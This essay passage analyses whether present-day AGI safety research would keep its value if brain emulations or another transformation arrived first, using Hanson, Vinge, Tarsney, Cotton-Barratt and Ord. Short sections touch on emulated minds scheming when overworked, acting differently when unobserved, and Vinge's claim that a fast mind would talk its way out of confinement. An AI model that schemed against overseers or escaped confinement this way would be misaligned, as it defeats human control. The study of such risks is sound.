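Ems as expensive as those in the memo might not count as an earlier transformation. At the memo's central figure of $40,000 an hour, each hour an em experiences would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on its speed. Even the $8,000 price would have to fall 80-fold to reach the $100 an hour at which Shlegeris thought life would get interesting. That would take about 13 years if the price halved every two years.

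The memo's figures are for today's chips, though, and any ems would run on later ones. Its author also expected AGI to come first, and so compared ems with AI that could do the same work for much less. If ems came first, that cheaper competitor wouldn't exist yet. Someone who takes the emulation scenario seriously should probably imagine ems that start near the memo's prices and get cheaper. The important question is then whether they get cheap before AGI arrives.

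Even 830,000 researcher-years would achieve less than one might expect. Hanson noted that in some cases where people have measured it, progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. By that rule, his ems would have 10,000 times as much labour as the memo's but make only 100 times as much progress. He used this to argue that ems wouldn't reach AGI almost at once, but diminishing returns would apply to safety research as well. Copies of a few hundred people would also tend to share blind spots.

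Fast ems would have trouble with experiments too. Salamon observed that computers would seem slower to them. This would help them monitor an AI by giving them more time to think about each thing it did. But a ten-day training run would feel like 27 years to an em at 1,000 times human speed, so ems could advance mathematics and theory much faster than experiments on large neural networks. Present-day experiments on AI systems would therefore keep more of their value than present-day theory, as long as the ems went on to build similar systems.

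### Could people trust them?

All of this assumes that the ems would want to help, and that they would stay the kind of people who did.

Eth thought that small copying errors wouldn't matter much, because brains are resilient. The memo expressed more doubt. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but common drugs and lack of sleep markedly affect mood and memory. An em also needs the right rules for how its connections change as it learns, and scientists know much less about those rules than about how signals travel between neurons. If the rules were slightly wrong, the em might seem fine in its first tests and then slowly become a different person. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would go through a year of these changes in under nine hours.

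A perfect copy of a human brain would have human faults. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, pointed out that people wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and that copying the whole brain would copy these weaknesses along with its strengths. They preferred to work out which features of the brain make people safe and build only those into AI. *3. Uploading*, part of an online series on AI and ethics, argued that humans aren't aligned with one another, so uploaded humans wouldn't be either.

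Someone might at least trust a copy of themselves. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that a more capable mind can share the goals of a less capable one, since a person could in principle run a faster copy of themselves that wanted the same things. But its author admits that the copy might scheme if the original made it work constantly for nothing. Many ems in Hanson's economy might have a similar reason to scheme, because their wages barely cover the cost of existing.

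It also matters which people get copied. Eth hoped that the public would insist on uploading especially ethical people, at least while the technology was new, but he saw that in Hanson's world the market would favor whoever was most profitable. Later copies might also differ more from the originals. *The Age of Em* allows for only limited tweaks to an em's mind, but Salamon warned that edited brains could "become inhuman fast". Anyone who tried to improve ems by trial and error would also create many damaged copies, and the people willing to do that to copies of themselves may not be cautious.

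Owners could prevent some of this drift by saving an em at its best and restarting it from that point whenever it changed. Salamon thought careful testing and restarting could make ems more predictable than any human institution, but she saw that people might object on moral grounds, and that a dictator could use the same method to keep everyone loyal. If any digital system deserves moral consideration, an em surely does. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that if AI systems deserve such consideration, it would be extremely hard to make them safe without mistreating them.

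Brain emulations with good values could still build an unsafe AGI. They would face the same temptation to cut corners as human developers, perhaps with only weeks to resolve their disagreements. As with any extra labour, their skill would help only if enough of it went to safety.

### What today's safety research could do for ems

Much of today's AGI safety research would be of little use for making brain emulations safe. Many researchers work on how to choose a training objective, specify what people value, or stop a system from finding ways to earn its reward without doing the task. An emulation would need none of this work, at least until somebody started modifying it.

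Research on how to use a system that might not be trustworthy would carry over better. People would still want to limit what an em could reach, monitor what it did, stop anyone stealing it, and find out whether it behaved differently when it thought nobody was looking. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, might be useful too. Mineault and colleagues thought its tools could one day help people understand and steer detailed models of whole brains, though they called this speculative. An em would be easier to study than a living brain in at least one way, because researchers could record every simulated neuron and run the same moment again.

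The work on values could become useful again when the ems started working on AGI. One approach is to let an AI learn what people value from their behaviour and feedback. Eth noted that this is limited by how much feedback people can give. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed could give far more, so methods that need too much human judgement today might become practical, although at $8,000 an hour, asking an em would cost more than asking a biological human.

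## Can we forecast AGI on the far side of another transformation?

adamShimi's reply to Shlegeris assumed that people can reason about the world after a transformation. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought there was one kind of transformation they couldn't see past. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and called its arrival "a point where our models must be discarded".

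Vinge argued that animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine the results of an action without trying it. He expected minds greater than ours to make a jump of the same size, then design still greater minds at shorter and shorter intervals. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the limit on forecasting first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. They used to set their unknowable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now they met "an opaque wall across the future" much sooner.

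Whether Vinge's wall blocks forecasts about ems depends on a distinction he made later in the same paper, between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, and "strong superhumanity", a different kind of mind. He found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. An em at 1,000 times human speed is superhuman only in the weak sense, and Vinge was willing to make predictions about minds like that. He thought one would talk its way out of confinement if its guards were a million times slower, and would probably burn out after a few weeks of outside time.

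Ems might fall beyond the point where Vinge thought forecasting fails. He listed copying and merging pieces of a self among the features of strong superhumanity, and ems could copy their whole selves from the start. But the first ems would still be people, with motives that economists, psychologists and historians have long studied.

Ems' discoveries would be much harder to predict than their motives. People in 1700 had brains like ours, but none could have described a transistor. An em society might do centuries of research in a year, and AGI would be one of the results. So even if Vinge's wall doesn't apply to ems, their inventions may be harder to forecast than their earnings.

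### How Hanson built his forecast

Hanson wrote *The Age of Em* partly to disprove the common view that nobody can foresee society after a disruptive technology. His method went roughly like this:

1. Assume the technology. Emulations exist, they are cheap, and their owners can copy them and run them at different speeds but can't redesign them much.
2. Keep other things as they are. If people do something today and nobody fully understands why, assume that ems will do it too. People swear, so ems will swear.
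3. Apply standard results from physics, computer science and the social sciences to one topic after another, preferring basic results that most experts accept.
4. Where one answer is clearly the most likely, take it. Where several seem about equally likely, take the one that is easiest to analyse. This is one reason Hanson's markets are competitive and lightly regulated.
5. Fit the answers together into a single consistent scenario, which other people can then vary.

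Hanson described the em era after it had settled down and mostly left out the transition, because a settled state is easier to work out. He told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he was doing much the same thing as an economic historian who describes every side of a past society and uses theory to fill the gaps, though he had fewer facts to start from.

Futurists more often write several short scenarios to cover a range of possibilities. Anders Sandberg, who has written on the ethics of brain emulation, discussed the difference in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*. He thought Hanson's method suited ems, because neuroscience and economics constrain them more than they constrain an AI built from scratch. But he also mentioned the well-known danger that each detail added to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to be true.

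Hanson worried about this too. In the conversation with Fitch, he defended his approach by saying that he almost never combined several details to reach a further conclusion. If he had inferred D from details A, B and C, he said, he would "really be stretching it". Readers could therefore reject most of the details individually and still accept the rest of the book.

### From cheap copies to low wages

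Wages are the best example of the method. Suppose that the hardware for an em lawyer costs $2 an hour to rent and that law firms pay em lawyers $30. Anyone with access to a good em lawyer can rent another computer, run a fully trained copy, and share out the other $28. As other people do the same, the supply of lawyers grows and firms can pay less. The wage keeps falling until one more copy would earn little more than the cost of its hardware. Human wages don't collapse like this, because it takes more than 20 years to raise and train another lawyer.

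Wages would fall even if most ems refused to work on these terms, because a single willing lawyer can supply any number of copies. According to *The Age of Em*, almost all wages would drop to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once companies had scanned 1,000 competing humans and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. In the example, that means $8 an hour or less. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* asked whether typical wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, which would make a big difference to the ems. A commenter under the review, apparently Hanson, guessed 10%.

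This inference relies on little more than supply and demand and the assumption that nobody manages to restrict copying. Hanson thought strong global coordination could restrict copying, but only with surveillance that would be hard to run. Sandberg considered the basic economics fairly robust, and thought cheap copying would transform the economy whether the workers were ems or AIs.

Hanson's forecast of economic growth is less secure. He estimated that today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to produce the equivalent of their own machines. The supply of human workers can't grow that fast, but factories could make the computers that ems run on, so he concluded that the whole economy might double every few weeks. Bryan Caplan disagreed in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, saying that the world economy would never double even in a year because there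 are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. One bad bottleneck would be enough to prevent such fast growth. If a new power station took two years to build, for example, the ems would have to wait for it however fast they thought.

The wage forecast would still hold if growth were slower, but a forecast of AGI might not, because the growth rate helps determine how much calendar time would pass between the first ems and AGI.

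### How accurate did he expect to be?

Hanson put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but thought similar scenarios were more likely. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 10% overall.

If the book were useless whenever its assumptions failed, the two figures would be consistent with a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, since a third of 30% is 10%. But both figures are minimums, and parts of the analysis might apply to other kinds of digital worker, so we can't work out how likely he thought ems were. Either figure would also be hard to check, because a reader in the em era could call the book useful for predicting low wages while ignoring its two pages on swearing.

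Caplan rated it much lower. Hanson had asked how his accuracy would compare with that of tenured social scientists given the same task. On Econlib, Caplan placed him at about the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for the number of forecasts. He argued that everything depends on which people get copied, and that no standard academic theory covers this. He thought at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves.

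The two economists agree more than this suggests. Hanson also expected employers to select for conformity, and told Fitch that ems would probably be less creative than people today. But their remaining disagreement could matter a great deal for AGI. Caplan thought that biological humans would stay in charge of politics and business if the ems were robot-like, so humans would presumably decide whether to build AGI. In Hanson's scenario humans are marginal and the ems would decide, though wages could be just as low as in Caplan's.

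Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, liked Hanson's book but thought its ems were too human. Ems have no bodies to harm and their owners can reload them from backups, so employers could give them something like a permanent stimulant that acts only on the parts of the brain that control attention. An employer might even control when a worker feels reward. Researchers could test such changes on thousands of copies at once. Alexander expected competition to turn ems into something too unlike humans to fall in love.

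This objection is serious because it uses Hanson's own premise. The competition that pushes wages down also rewards anyone who finds a more profitable way to alter a mind. Hanson answers that brains are too complicated to change much. He may be right, but no ems exist yet to test this on. If he is wrong, ems could become the kind of mind Vinge thought we can't predict, perhaps quite early in the em era.

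Critics also doubted that Hanson had always applied neutral, standard theory. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, noted that the book has several pages on prediction markets, a longstanding interest of Hanson's, but little on how they relate to ems. He also found some of the extrapolations strained, such as Hanson's use of an article about the size of Amazon's data centres to support a claim about the benefits of large em cities.

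### Where the forecast stops

These objections matter less to someone who wants to forecast AGI than the scope of Hanson's book. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the age of em runs from the time when ems can cheaply replace humans in almost all jobs until the economy changes again "to something new, I know not what". His book therefore describes a world in which somebody might build AGI, but not how AGI arrives.

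The book does make one claim about timing, that the em economy would double many times before human-level AI software appeared. Bayesian Investor counted this among its most uncertain assumptions, because it requires intelligence to be so hard to understand that ems live through many subjective centuries without building it from scratch. Hanson treated AI as a subject for a separate study, and in *Detailed Description of “AI as Software Broad Analysis”* (Hanson, 2015) he asked the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on risks from technology, to pay for one.

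A forecast of AGI after ems would need several more links, and *The Age of Em* gives only hints about them:

| What a forecaster would need to know | What Hanson's scenario offers |
|---|---|
| How would ems build AGI? | Cheap labour leads programmers to put performance ahead of abstraction, and a very fast team might spend its subjective lifetime on one system |
| Who would build it? | Large firms, a few big city-states and "clans" of copies of the same person compete with one another |
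| Could anyone slow them down? | Strong central rulers are more feasible than today, but worldwide limits are hard to enforce |
| How long would it take? | Many doublings of the em economy |

The hint about programming is relevant because software that sacrifices abstraction for speed may be harder to inspect for safety. A forecaster would also have to know whether today's safety results had survived and whether the ems would want to use them.

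Hanson said he avoided joining links like these together. If a forecaster is 70% sure of each of five links, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. This would be a poor basis for a project that needs the whole chain, but a project that needs only the first link would still have a 70% chance of that link holding.

Holding other things fixed is also a problem, because something would have to explain why emulation came before AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reported that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, put it one to four years away. Emulation could come first only if it advanced extremely fast or something held AI back.

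The forecast depends on why ems arrived before AGI. If AI companies had run into a deep technical obstacle, ems would probably need new methods to get past it, and today's safety research might not fit those methods. If governments had banned AGI when the companies were close to building it, ems would inherit nearly finished designs, and today's research might fit them very well. A forecaster who just adds ems to the present world misses this difference. Hanson recognized part of this problem in a comment on Daily Speculations, where he said that his forecasts depended less on when ems arrived than on society not changing too much before then.

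### The record of long-range forecasts

Hanson had some evidence that long-range forecasting can work. One study scored about a thousand published technology forecasts and found them significantly more accurate than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, correctly predicted population size, and a later assessment found it 80% correct on computers and communication and 50% correct on other technology. Hanson had also worked on Xanadu, an early hypertext project whose members correctly anticipated many key features of the World Wide Web.

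Alexander thought this was much easier than what Hanson was attempting. Most of the forecasts looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and many were simple numerical estimates. The one example with a similar scope was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, who tried to describe life a century later. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures across the world, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples, the extermination of all insects, and an English alphabet without C, X and Q. Alexander judged only eight of the 28 predictions (29%) even somewhat correct.

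Watkins also had an advantage over anyone forecasting AGI that arrives after ems, because 1900 and 2000 belong to the same era in Hanson's division of history into foraging, farming and industry. He did badly even without having to see past a change of the kind Hanson expected ems to bring. The examples show that people can see some way ahead within an era, especially when they extend a trend or are building the technology themselves, but they provide very little evidence about forecasts that cross from one era into the next.

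Long-range forecasting is hard to improve with practice. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, pointed out that forecasters improve by making predictions, checking them and adjusting, but they have to wait many years to check a prediction about an event many years away. They can practise on past events whose outcomes they don't know, though he considered this an imperfect substitute.

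Forecasts of AGI are unreliable even without another transformation first. Sarma and colleagues noted that the field has no resolved forecasts, so nobody can check whether events that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They also described a large survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than a survey from the previous year. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap is odd, because machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Rewording the same question can also change the answers by 10 to 15 years. Forecasts of AGI after emulation have all these problems, plus the uncertainty about ems.

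### Forecasts with an "if"

Another weakness of conditional forecasts is that nobody can score them unless the condition comes true. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that AGI will follow within two years if ems arrive by 2040, and another gives 20%. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If ems arrive by 2040 and AGI follows within two years, the first forecaster scores 0.01 and the second 0.64, where lower is better. If ems don't arrive by 2040, neither gets a score, so we don't learn whose judgment was better.

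Hanson told Horgan that if the future deserves a hundred books, every scenario with at least a 1% chance should have its own. This seems a sensible way to explore the future but a slow way to learn who does it well. If there were a hundred scenarios with a 1% chance each, and exactly one had to happen, readers could check only one book against what happened.

Forecasters could practice on questions whose conditions are likely to be settled soon. They might ask what AI companies would do if somebody emulated a mouse brain by 2030, and then what would happen if somebody emulated a monkey's. Accurate answers would be mildly encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the same people could predict what a society of emulated humans would do.

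Sarma and colleagues still recommended asking more conditional questions, because ordinary forecasts often don't help anyone decide what to do. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether she could change that chance. They suggested asking how the forecast would change under different investments or diplomatic strategies.

The same idea implies that a safety researcher needs a forecast of two probabilities, the chance that AGI goes well after emulation if she does her research and the chance if she doesn't. The retained share *r* depends on the difference between them, and a forecaster could predict the date of AGI perfectly without knowing that difference. Even if ems did come first, we could observe only one of the two outcomes, because she would either have done the research or not.

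### Forecasting without planning

Hanson thought that people can forecast the world after a transformation, but that they should mostly not prepare for AGI far in advance, because people usually need a concrete system in front of them before they can fix its problems. He told AI Impacts that it was a fine time to work on computer security or deepfakes, where people could already see what was going wrong. But even if people in the year 1000 had guessed that rivals might one day need treaties against building certain weapons, he doubted they could have done anything useful about it.

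Hanson's *The Age of Em* does recommend preparing for the em era by owning assets other than the ability to earn a wage and by saving money to spend on good causes later. Someone can follow the advice about assets without knowing what ems will be doing in the third month of their era. The advice has no concrete phases after the transformation, so it passes Shlegeris's test for a sensible plan. The book therefore supports adamShimi's claim that we can assume a transformation and reason about what follows, but it gives little support to the idea that we can plan detailed technical work for after the transformation.

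People can also plan with much less than a forecast. Sarma and colleagues pointed out that defence planners prepare for wars without first agreeing on how probable they are. They pick plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and work out how to respond. For AGI, the study recommended choosing in advance which observable signs would make people revise their plans, such as AI systems carrying out more than half of AI research.

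A safety researcher could treat emulation the same way, by assuming that AGI will come first, watching for progress in emulation, and changing direction if it started to catch up. This would work only if she had enough warning, which Hanson thought would depend on which of three technologies was ready last. He thought people would see ems coming if it was cheap computers or brain scanning, but that ems could arrive as a surprise if it was the models of brain cells.

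## How much value does the added uncertainty take away?

In a comment on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, adamShimi suggested that the only downside of planning past a transformation might be added uncertainty. How much value this uncertainty takes away depends on how much researchers must predict correctly about the future for their project to help anyone.

### Two kinds of not knowing

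Nobody knows which transformation might come before AGI, and nobody knows exactly what would follow any particular one. The law of total variance separates these two kinds of uncertainty. Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around their average, and its square root is the standard deviation. If Y is the value of a project and X is whichever transformation happens, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

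The first term is the spread of outcomes after each transformation, averaged over the transformations. The second is the spread between their averages.

Suppose a project would save later safety researchers an average of 50 years of work if AGI comes next, with a standard deviation of 10. If something else comes first, it's equally likely to be brain emulation or a war. The project would save an average of 80 years after emulation, because many more researchers would use it, and 20 after a war. The standard deviation is 20 in both cases, so the variance within each case is 20², or 400. The two averages are each 30 years from the overall average of 50, which adds 30², or 900. The total variance is 1,300, which gives a standard deviation of about 36.

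The outcomes are more than three times as spread out as before, but the average is still 50. A funder who wants to save as much work as possible on average has no reason to mind the wider spread. A cautious funder might, because a war would damage every safety project at once, and funding a hundred of them wouldn't reduce that risk.

In this example, even a book like Hanson's that forecast the em era perfectly would only reduce the variance from 1,300 to 1,100, and the standard deviation from 36 to 33, because most of the uncertainty is about which transformation comes.

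Lehner, Deser and colleagues similarly separated the uncertainty in climate projections into three parts: how much people will emit, how strongly the climate responds, and natural variability. Not knowing the emissions is like not knowing which transformation will come, and the other two parts are like not knowing what follows it. But they could run seven climate models many times from different starting conditions and see how much the results varied. Nobody can do that with societies after brain emulation, so the figures in examples like mine are only illustrations.

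### When uncertainty does lower the average

The average value of research falls if researchers have to aim their work at one form of the problem. Suppose that AGI will take one of three forms if no transformation comes first, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After a transformation, it could take any of ten equally likely forms, including the one that was most likely before. A project aimed at that form is worth 1 if AGI takes it and 0 otherwise. A more general project is worth 0.25 whatever happens.

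| | AGI comes next | Something else comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Work aimed at the likeliest form | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| General work | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The aimed project loses five-sixths of its value and the general one loses nothing, so the ranking reverses.

A researcher has to choose a project before she knows whether something else will come before AGI. If *p* is the chance that it does, the aimed project is worth 0.6 − 0.5*p*, which stays above 0.25 until *p* reaches 0.7. At *p* = 0.4, the highest chance consistent with Shlegeris's figures, the project is still worth 0.4. She should therefore keep aiming at the most likely form of AGI unless she is fairly confident that AGI won't come next. If that form couldn't occur at all after a transformation, she should switch once *p* exceeds about 0.58.

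This reversal depends on the assumption that the aimed project is worthless if AGI takes a form it wasn't designed for. If the project were worth 0.3 in each of those forms, it would be worth 0.72 if AGI came next and 0.37 after a transformation, so it would beat the general project in both cases. Barnett's view that safety engineering depends on small details supports the assumption that it would be worthless. That assumption probably holds for a patch to one particular training method, and less well for a test of whether a system is deceiving people.

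Uncertainty also matters more if the work could do harm. Suppose the aimed project is worth 1 in the right form but −0.2 in each of the others. Its expected value is still 0.52 if AGI comes next, but −0.08 after a transformation, which is worse than not doing the project. A listener at Shlegeris's talk suggested that safety researchers might do harm by discovering something that helps people build more powerful AI. Shlegeris agreed, and thought safety research was especially likely to run into dangerous questions because it often involves working out what early AGI systems will look like. Early work could also lock in a poor choice or crowd out better efforts, according to Convergence Analysis.

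Much of the harm disappears if people can later ignore bad work. A result that is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 has an average value of 10 if people are stuck with it and 30 if they can discard it. If the possible values widen to 100 and −80, the average is still 10 if people are stuck with the result, but it rises to 50 if they can discard it. More uncertainty can therefore make a research paper more valuable, provided that readers can tell whether it's any good. It doesn't do the same for a law or a technical standard that everyone already depends on.

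### Tarsney's model of erasure

The discussion so far has assumed at most one transformation. Over a longer period there could be several, and each might wipe out what people had achieved before it. Tarsney modelled this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects on the far future.

Tarsney considers someone who spends $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction, which slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now. The benefit lasts until a later event makes it irrelevant whether the effort succeeded. A war might destroy the civilisation anyway, or, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might evolve and take their place. Tarsney assumes such events arrive at a constant average rate.

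In the simpler of his two versions, people never settle other stars, and the expected value of the spending is

EV = Δ × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt

Here Δ is the increase in the chance that civilisation survives the 1,000 years, v is the value it then produces each year, T is how long it could last, and λ is the yearly rate of cancelling events. (Tarsney writes *p* for Δ and *r* for λ, but those letters already stand for the chance of coming first and the retained share.) The term e^(−λt) is the chance that no cancelling event has happened by time t. If T is very long, the expression is approximately Δ × v / λ.

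Tarsney deliberately chose a very low Δ of 2 in 100 trillion, and set v at 6 billion healthy years of life per year. With one cancelling event every million years on average, the $1 million buys

(2 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (6 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 120 healthy years of life

He estimated that the same money would buy 10,000 if spent on public health in poor countries. Reducing extinction risk does better only if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 83 million years. If people do settle other stars, civilisation becomes far more valuable over time, and reducing extinction risk does better even if cancelling events happen once every 7,400 years.

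For safety research, the useful part of this is e^(−λt), the chance that today's work still has value when AGI arrives in t years. If there is a 2% chance each year of a transformation that wipes out that value, the work has a 67% chance of keeping it if AGI is 20 years away and a 37% chance if AGI is 50 years away.

Tarsney meant the model only for times at least 1,000 years away, not for the next few decades. He thought people could predict general trends that far ahead, but not particular events. He defended the constant rate partly because it made longtermism harder to defend, and partly because the risks that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new risks may replace any that fade.

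A constant rate describes emulation poorly, because emulation has almost no chance of arriving next year and a better chance later. Suppose the yearly chance of a transformation rises steadily from zero to 4% over 20 years. The work then has a 67% chance of surviving to year 20, the same as at a constant 2%, but its chance of surviving to year 5 is 97.5% instead of 90.5%. If AGI is close, the constant rate understates the chance that today's research will survive until AGI arrives.

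Being unsure of the rate raises the expected value above what the average rate would give. Suppose the yearly rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. Today's work then has a 95% chance of surviving 50 years at the low rate and an 8% chance at the high one, so its overall chance is about 52%. Using the average rate, 2.55%, would give only 28%. Uncertainty had a similar effect in Tarsney's results, where it made the case for longtermism much more robust, although the case then depended heavily on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

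The model's least fitting assumption is that the first event erases everything. That makes sense for a civilisation, which either exists or doesn't, but some research could survive a war. If each transformation leaves a fraction *k* of the value, the expected share that survives to time t becomes e^(−λ(1 − *k*)t). With a 2% annual rate, 20 years and *k* = 0.5, the expected share is 82% instead of 67%.

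Even for unfinished work, *k* could be well above zero. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI researchers could one day take up very incomplete safety agendas, and that without them people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Emulated researchers could also take up such agendas. An outline would save them less work than a finished result, but it might point them towards a question they would otherwise miss.

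### Only people alive now can prepare for an early arrival

The calculations so far measure how much a project would help if AGI came after a transformation. They leave out how many other people would be working on the problem by then. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that people today have a special reason to prepare for AI that comes soon, even if that is unlikely, because "only we are in a position to mitigate early risks", while many others will have a chance to work on risks that arrive late.

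The argument relies on diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt suggested that when nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it grows with the logarithm of the total work. An extra year of work then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work people will have done by the time they need the solution. If a problem will get ten times as much work in total, an extra year spent on it does a tenth as much good.

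To compare work on AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives in the 50 years after that, he multiplied three ratios. He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford to estimate each one, and used the medians:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, because people can see nearer problems more clearly.
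- The late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

The product is 3.3, so an extra year of work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was much less likely.

He also tried a model in which work done now attracts more work later, which favoured the late problem by a factor of about 1.5. He thought the truth was probably somewhere between the two models. The estimates varied a lot, from 1.4 to 30 for the last ratio, and switching from one person's figures to another's could reverse the conclusion.

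The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about whether AGI or emulation comes first. If AGI does, only people working before any transformation can prepare for it, whereas ems can help if emulation comes first. Suppose there is a 90% chance that emulation comes first, and that the problem would then get ten times as much work in total. Ignoring any difference in relevance, an extra year spent preparing for AGI to come next is worth about 1.1 times as much as a year spent preparing for AGI after ems ((0.1 / 0.9) × 10), even though the second scenario is nine times as likely.

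This is a problem for Shlegeris's remark that he would de-prioritise safety work if he expected emulation before AI. It seems he would have to be very confident of that, or have something much better to do. We can't use the ratio to judge whether other work is much better, because it compares two kinds of safety work with each other, not safety work with, say, preventing plagues.

A war would reverse the argument. If it left so few researchers that the problem got half as much total work as it would if AGI came next, an extra year of preparation for the post-war world would be worth twice as much, before accounting for how likely each world is. People today would then have a special reason to prepare both for AGI coming next and for a world where hardly anyone is left to work on the problem.

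Cotton-Barratt also thought that early scenarios might justify making assumptions about the form AI will take, so that researchers solve at least some cases. In the example with three forms and ten, researchers could aim at the most likely form in case AGI comes next, and do general work for the world after a transformation. He suspected that people would neglect the early scenarios because they hate looking silly. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for a 1% chance will very probably seem to have wasted their time, even if they were right to prepare.

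Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that early scenarios are more neglected but argues that later ones have advantages too, because people would have more time to learn and build up resources. For example, the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight more years.

Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover, which Cotton-Barratt's simple ratio leaves out. In its two sets of estimates, that future is about 30% and 50% better if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it happens by 2027. A researcher would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in the early case to do as much good. Forethought thought that people who could start useful work immediately might well manage this, but that funders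 should focus on dates closer to 2035. The estimates are rough, and Forethought notes that making them on another day could have changed which date came out best.

Shlegeris's view that AGI would matter less after emulation belongs in the calculation in the same way. If success after emulation were worth half as much, the ratio would double.

### When is it worth waiting?

Waiting has value when new information would change what someone does and still leave time to do it. In the example with ten forms, general work is worth 0.25 after a transformation. A researcher who waits until she knows the form can aim at it and get the full value of 1, provided she has enough time before AGI arrives. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting is better than general work when a transformation happens and *q* is above 0.25.

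But she has to decide now, and AGI might come next. Suppose that if it does, she learns its form too late to do anything. Waiting is then worth *p* × *q*.

| | Aim now | General work now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| *p* = 0.4, *q* = 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

If the chance of a transformation before AGI is 40%, waiting is only as good as acting now, even if a researcher is certain to have enough time afterwards. Waiting is clearly better when a transformation is very likely and would leave a reasonable interval before AGI. Hanson's short em era might not leave a biological researcher enough time.

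These figures overstate the value lost by waiting a short time. People learn about AI designs gradually, so a researcher who postpones one experiment for six months until a new system comes out may lose very little. She can also do general work in the meantime and apply it to the new system later.

There is also no harm in waiting if nobody can act yet, as in Hanson's example of people in the year 1000 preparing for nuclear war. Some problems of a world with ems may be like that. But other opportunities disappear as people make decisions. Shlegeris gave the example of software for a satellite that carries nuclear weapons and can't be updated for 40 years. Its designers should think about security at the start, because early choices can make the system much easier or harder to secure. If AI developers are making choices like that now, a safety researcher who waits for more information will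 get it too late to change the design.

Some work also takes so long that people have to start before they know whether they'll need it. Forethought's examples include reaching out to school and university students and building up AI safety research in China. If it takes six years to train a good safety researcher and a transformation comes two years before AGI, the training has to start at least four years before the transformation. Researchers also can't save their working time for later, as donors can with money.

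## Which kinds of safety research would keep their value?

Safety research produces theorems, experimental results, trained people and rules, and an earlier transformation could destroy some of these while leaving others intact. To keep its value, a piece of work has to reach the people who build AGI, fit the system they build, and give them something they wouldn't have had anyway. The retained share is roughly the product of three ratios, each comparing the world after a transformation with a world where AGI comes next:

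r = reach × fit × need

Suppose a nuclear war makes a paper half as likely to reach AGI developers and 80% as likely to fit their system, but they need it twice as much because few other people are working on the problem. The paper keeps 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 80% of its value. After brain emulation, the paper might be as likely to reach developers as it is today, and again 80% as likely to fit their system. But if emulated researchers would have found nine-tenths of it themselves, it keeps only 1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of its value.

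### Ord's five effects

Work on a distant risk can be worth much more at one time than at another. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave five reasons in 2014:

| Effect | How it works | What it favours doing early |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its form or how to deal with it | Nothing; specific research should wait |
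| Course setting | A correction does more good the earlier people make it | Working out which risks and approaches deserve effort |
| Self-improvement | People benefit for longer from skills they gain early | Education, training and better-run organisations |
| Growth | Early labour can bring in more labour later | Recruiting, fundraising and investment |
| Serial depth | Some steps can't start until others finish | Long chains of new research |

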